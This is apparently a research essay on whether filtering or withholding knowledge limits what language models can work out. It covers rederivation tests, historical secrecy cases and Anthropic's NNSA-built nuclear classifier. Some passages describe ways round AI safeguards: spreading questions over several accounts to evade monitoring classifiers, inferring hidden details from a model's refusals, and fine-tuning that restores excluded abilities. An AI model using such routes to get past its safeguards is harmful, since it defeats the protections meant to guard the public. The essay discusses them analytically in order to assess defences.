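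In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that smaller open models had almost no ability to combine facts learned in training. They trained the models on facts about fictional people, such as one person's birth year and the fact that a second person was born in the same year. The models did no better than chance when asked for the second person's birth year, and placing the two facts side by side in the training text hardly helped. When the facts were in the prompt, the main model got 85 to 100 per cent of answers right across the six kinds of question.

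The difference may come from what the training rewarded. Knowing that a code name stands for Paris helps a model predict thousands of distances, but a model can memorise birth years one at a time and gains nothing in training by combining them. Combining hazardous facts scattered through a corpus may or may not help a model in training.

Later work has tested a wider range of inferences, but on tasks not much closer to real hazards. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o learned facts about fictitious chatbots, then used them to infer which chatbot had produced a set of sample replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models that learned to make risky choices and could afterwards describe themselves as risky, although no training example had described them that way.

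A current model may not need this ability, because it can write down the facts it remembers and reason from them. Even Hu's models reasoned well when the facts were in their context. When Hu and colleagues trained their models to recall the relevant facts first, the models got better at comparing two people's birth years, but not at answering questions that required recalling a relation between people.

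### Withholding a known result

A more demanding test would withhold a known discovery from a model and see whether the model can rediscover it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes doing this by unlearning a result together with the knowledge that leads directly to it. The test works only if unlearning removes that knowledge, because if the result were only suppressed, the model could pass by recovering it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that experts choose a historical breakthrough and give the system only what people knew before it.

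A few groups have tried something similar with models trained only on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes two attempts. In one, Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. One of its answers included the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to light quanta, but the model mostly imitated the phrasing of old physics without following the argument.

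Nick Levine and colleagues built the other model, Talkie. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing such models on later inventions such as the helicopter and on Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. To keep out later knowledge, the builders avoided modern AI tools for transcribing scanned pages, because these tools can insert present-day facts into old text. The model could still sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

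Later knowledge got past filters based on publication date, even though a date is about the simplest label a document can have. This is discouraging for anyone who filters by hazard, which is harder to label. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, counting correct answers about events after the cutoff as a sign of contamination. A developer filtering out hazardous biology can't check for leaks as cleanly, because a correct answer might also come from legitimate biology that the developer meant to keep.

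Models trained on old text rarely make discoveries, but this is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues more broadly that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have proposed those assumptions. If he is right, filtering could keep a model from reaching a new theory, but not from working out the consequences of a known one.

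### From small models to current ones

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested current models' reasoning in *TheoPhysEval*, using 50 physics research problems whose answers nobody had published. A typical problem would take an expert in the right specialty about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent with web access and 92 per cent without it. Many of the problems depend on formulas from earlier papers, so the researchers conclude that leading models have memorised much of the literature.

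This comes close to a rederivation test, since the model had to reach results that were not in print. However, some contributors had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so answers may have leaked. The problems were also chosen to be solvable with known techniques. AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though Chandra and colleagues note that these agents had solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. *PHYRD* (2026), which has 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 on extending them to changed conditions, found that models still fail partly because they miss steps in the theoretical argument.

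The filtering experiments used models without anything like this ability. O'Brien's models had 6.9 billion weights and no training in following instructions, and the largest model with word-level filtering had 1.8 billion. The finding that filtering works better in larger models is based on how well they predict medical text, so it does not show whether a model that reasons well could work out what is missing. Open models, for which filtering matters most, are also weaker than the best closed ones. In the physics test, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 per cent with the web and 50 per cent without it.

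How well a filter protects probably depends on the kind of knowledge it removes. If a developer deletes a formula, a model that has read the surrounding papers may quickly derive it again. But many WMDP questions concern laboratory observations, which a model often cannot predict by reasoning alone. Filtering should work better for that kind of knowledge, at least when the model has no search tool.

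## What happened when release was controlled in practice

Administrators of sensitive databases needed controls before anyone had solved the aggregation problem, so they used makeshift ones. Ashby and colleagues reviewed these in 1996 and found a serious drawback in every one. The survey predates chatbots, so comparing its findings with current practice is a matter of interpretation, but many of the same weaknesses recur in AI companies' controls.

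### Makeshift controls, then and now

The simplest control is to store everything at the level of the most sensitive collection and admit only people cleared for all of it, so that nobody can assemble a collection they should not see. But most of the data may be harmless, and people without clearance lose access even if they need it. Before any data can be released at a lower level, someone has to review it, usually by hand and on paper. Ashby and colleagues thought this review alone made the control impractical in many places.

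The closest AI practice is to leave a subject out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on genomes instead of text, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model did poorly on those viruses, as intended. James Black and colleagues later found that further training on such genomes restored some of the missing ability. Evo 2's weights and many viral genomes are public, whereas a document kept at the highest classification level stays in secure storage.

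An administrator can instead let users run only prepared queries. One might return the number of employees in a department, and another a few phone numbers at a time. These queries don't track what each user has already asked for, so a patient user can still collect the whole phone list. They also frustrate users with unusual questions, as Glukhov's approved templates for chatbots would. An ordinary output filter permits any question, but if it checks one answer at a time, it doesn't track what a user has already received either.

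Auditing means searching the logs for users who gather unusually many records. It detects this gathering but doesn't prevent it. In 1996 a security officer typically read the logs by hand, long afterwards, and a careful user could escape notice by gathering records slowly. AI companies have better tools. The safeguards Anthropic described in 2025 include fast classifiers that block harmful answers in real time, and more powerful ones that search conversations afterwards for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Software can process far more text than a security officer could read, but it may still miss someone who spreads a few questions over several accounts.

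According to the survey, complete protection would require the system to keep a record of everything each user has already seen and check it before every answer. This had long seemed impossible, but in 1994 Amihai Motro, Donald Marks and Sushil Jajodia proposed a way to do it for simple databases. The owner names a sensitive group, such as the employees in Building 1, and limits how many of its records one user may see. The system tracks which records each user has seen, so asking for the same one twice doesn't count twice. It also accounts for equivalent descriptions, so if all of Division A works in Building 1, the limit covers questions about Division A too. The method handled only a single table and simple conditions. A chatbot would need a way to tell when two differently worded answers give away the same fact, which is much harder.

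The last option is to keep everything at the highest level and release single items on request. Ashby and colleagues compare this to a telephone operator who will look up one employee's number but never hand over the phone book. The operator can check that the caller at least knows the employee's name and workplace, and notice when someone calls too often. The scheme stops working when there are too many requests.

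Vetted access to AI models avoids that bottleneck because the provider judges the user instead of each request. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards exempt some users from the blocking classifiers. This works more like a clearance than like the telephone operator, and it does not control aggregation by those users. They could also pass on what they learn, a weakness that the survey found in ordinary access permissions.

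### A weapon design from open literature

None of these controls helps much if people can assemble the sensitive collection from material that is already public. In the spring of 1964, before China had tested its first bomb, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out whether this was possible by asking a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, has released some of the papers from this project, called the Nth Country Experiment.

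To keep secrets from the physicists, the organisers separated them from the rest of the laboratory, because even a colleague's reaction might have told them whether they were on the right track. Support staff could run experiments for them, but only with techniques from the open literature. The physicists still needed clearances, because American law treats most information about nuclear explosives as secret from the moment someone works it out.

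After three person-years of work, the physicists had what the laboratory called a "credible" design. In press interviews summarised in the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), participants said its expected power was about that of the Hiroshima bomb. The experiment is good evidence that withholding documents will not stop trained people who have time and the support of a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about beginners, and it did not test whether the physicists could build the bomb.

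It is also unclear how good the design was. The Nuclear Museum reports that two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked it with computer codes the physicists did not have and disagreed with some of the results. Officials blacked out so much of this critique before releasing it that outsiders cannot tell how serious the disagreement was.

### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland had far less training. He was a freelance journalist with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 he began an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no clearance, but over six months he read what he could find, toured weapons plants and interviewed government employees, usually telling them why he was there. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged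 his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had managed it. When Rathjens saw a draft of the article, he sent it to the Department of Energy, which went to court to stop publication.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government turned the aggregation problem into a legal claim by replying that it could censor even public information if that information, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

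The judge, Robert Warren, did not have to rely on that claim alone, because he found in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that some concepts in the article were not public, as the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn. But he also considered the skill needed to combine public facts. Morland had to tell relevant information from irrelevant and guess correctly where that information ran out. Warren recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary idea out of their work on chain reactions, and that for about a year no other physicist noticed.

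Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he worried that it would help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. AI companies judge an answer similarly, by how much it adds to what the user could already do. Wrongly banning the article would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, so Warren banned publication.

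During the six-month ban, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the library at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, after officials had declassified it by mistake. Scientists at a third government laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have deduced from public sources. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out a design as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979. A month later Morland published corrections, based partly on what he had learned during the case.

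Trying to keep the secret had therefore helped to reveal it. Ashby and colleagues gave a milder warning that labelling a collection as sensitive may draw attention to it. A chatbot's refusals might also draw attention to what they protect. If a model answers nine versions of a question and refuses the tenth, the user learns something about which detail matters.

Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified them. For other subjects, the general rule is in Obama's order, which lets officials classify a compilation for what it reveals as a whole, but only if the information belongs to the government or is under its control. The order would not let them classify an article about a pathogen that a journalist assembled from published papers. The Federation of American Scientists had anticipated such a case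 in 1979, when it told Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish.

We can't judge from these two stories how often secrecy fails. Morland became famous because he succeeded, whereas an amateur who gave up would have had nothing to publish. We know that Rathjens's students failed only because Rathjens became part of the case. Governments also have good reason not to announce which secrets nobody has worked out.

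### Criteria from people who cannot explain them

Anthropic had a different problem when it wanted to know whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The people best able to recognise a dangerous answer were not free to explain why it was dangerous. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, and for the government's laboratories.

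NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and gave it to Anthropic at a classification level the company was allowed to see. In effect, the agency sanitized its own expertise by releasing criteria while keeping the secrets. People who knew the secrets made the hard judgement about what the criteria might reveal.

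Anthropic built a classifier from the list. It could not show the agency its users' private conversations, so it tested the classifier on artificial prompts modelled on examples from NNSA. The set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked whether the results matched the intended labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. In preliminary tests, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

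These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the rate of false alarms matters much more than the test suggests. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would still have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of the test's 80 or so harmless prompts. If that were the true rate, and one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, there would be about ten false alarms for every harmful conversation caught.

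The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Another program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. Aggregation helped the defender here, because the conversations together provided context that each lacked alone. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic. Those rates would be useful because, in Chen's work on data filtering, the classifier that did best on artificial documents had failed on real ones.

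Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that if Claude's training data never included nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But the Nth Country physicists also started without secrets, so a sufficiently capable model might become dangerous without being trained on classified material. The published tests do not show whether Claude is near that point. They measure how well the classifier's labels match the intended ones, not how much an unblocked answer would help, and Anthropic has not reported what NNSA's testers obtained from the model.

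### A forgotten fact that anyone could check

In October 2026 a model recovered something that a government agency had never disclosed. In 2000 the US standards institute, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign data and so prove where it came from. Each curve depends on a published number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to plant a hidden weakness. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had derived them from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding out where the seeds came from.

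Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds were "just timestamps", produced by an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and that the model solved it in less than half an hour. Leaving out the joke may have helped, since it had misled human searchers.

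Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes confirming the answer with his own program. The generator produces one byte at a time, and each run of 20 bytes is a candidate seed. For the P-256 curve, the generator starts from the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed. About half of the seeds that pass every known test never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for this.

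This was an unusually easy kind of inference, because the model could check its guesses against the published seeds. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, and a computer can try them all. A seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong theory has practically no chance of producing a match. The difficult part was thinking of the right generator. Under Denning and Morgenstern's measure, which ignores effort, the origin would count as disclosed from the day the seeds appeared, but people did not find it for a quarter of a century.

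Nobody was guarding the answer, either. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the NSA engineers who made the seeds could no longer remember how they had done it. The case therefore provides little evidence about secrets that an agency actively protects. A company is also more likely to announce a puzzle its model solved than the ones it failed to solve.

Someone who guesses a missing step in hazardous biology usually has no published number to check the guess against, and has to test it in a laboratory. Computer security is closer to the case of the seeds, since an attacker can often test a guess by running the code. Withholding a fact is likely to give less protection in computer security, because a model can try many possibilities and keep the one that works.
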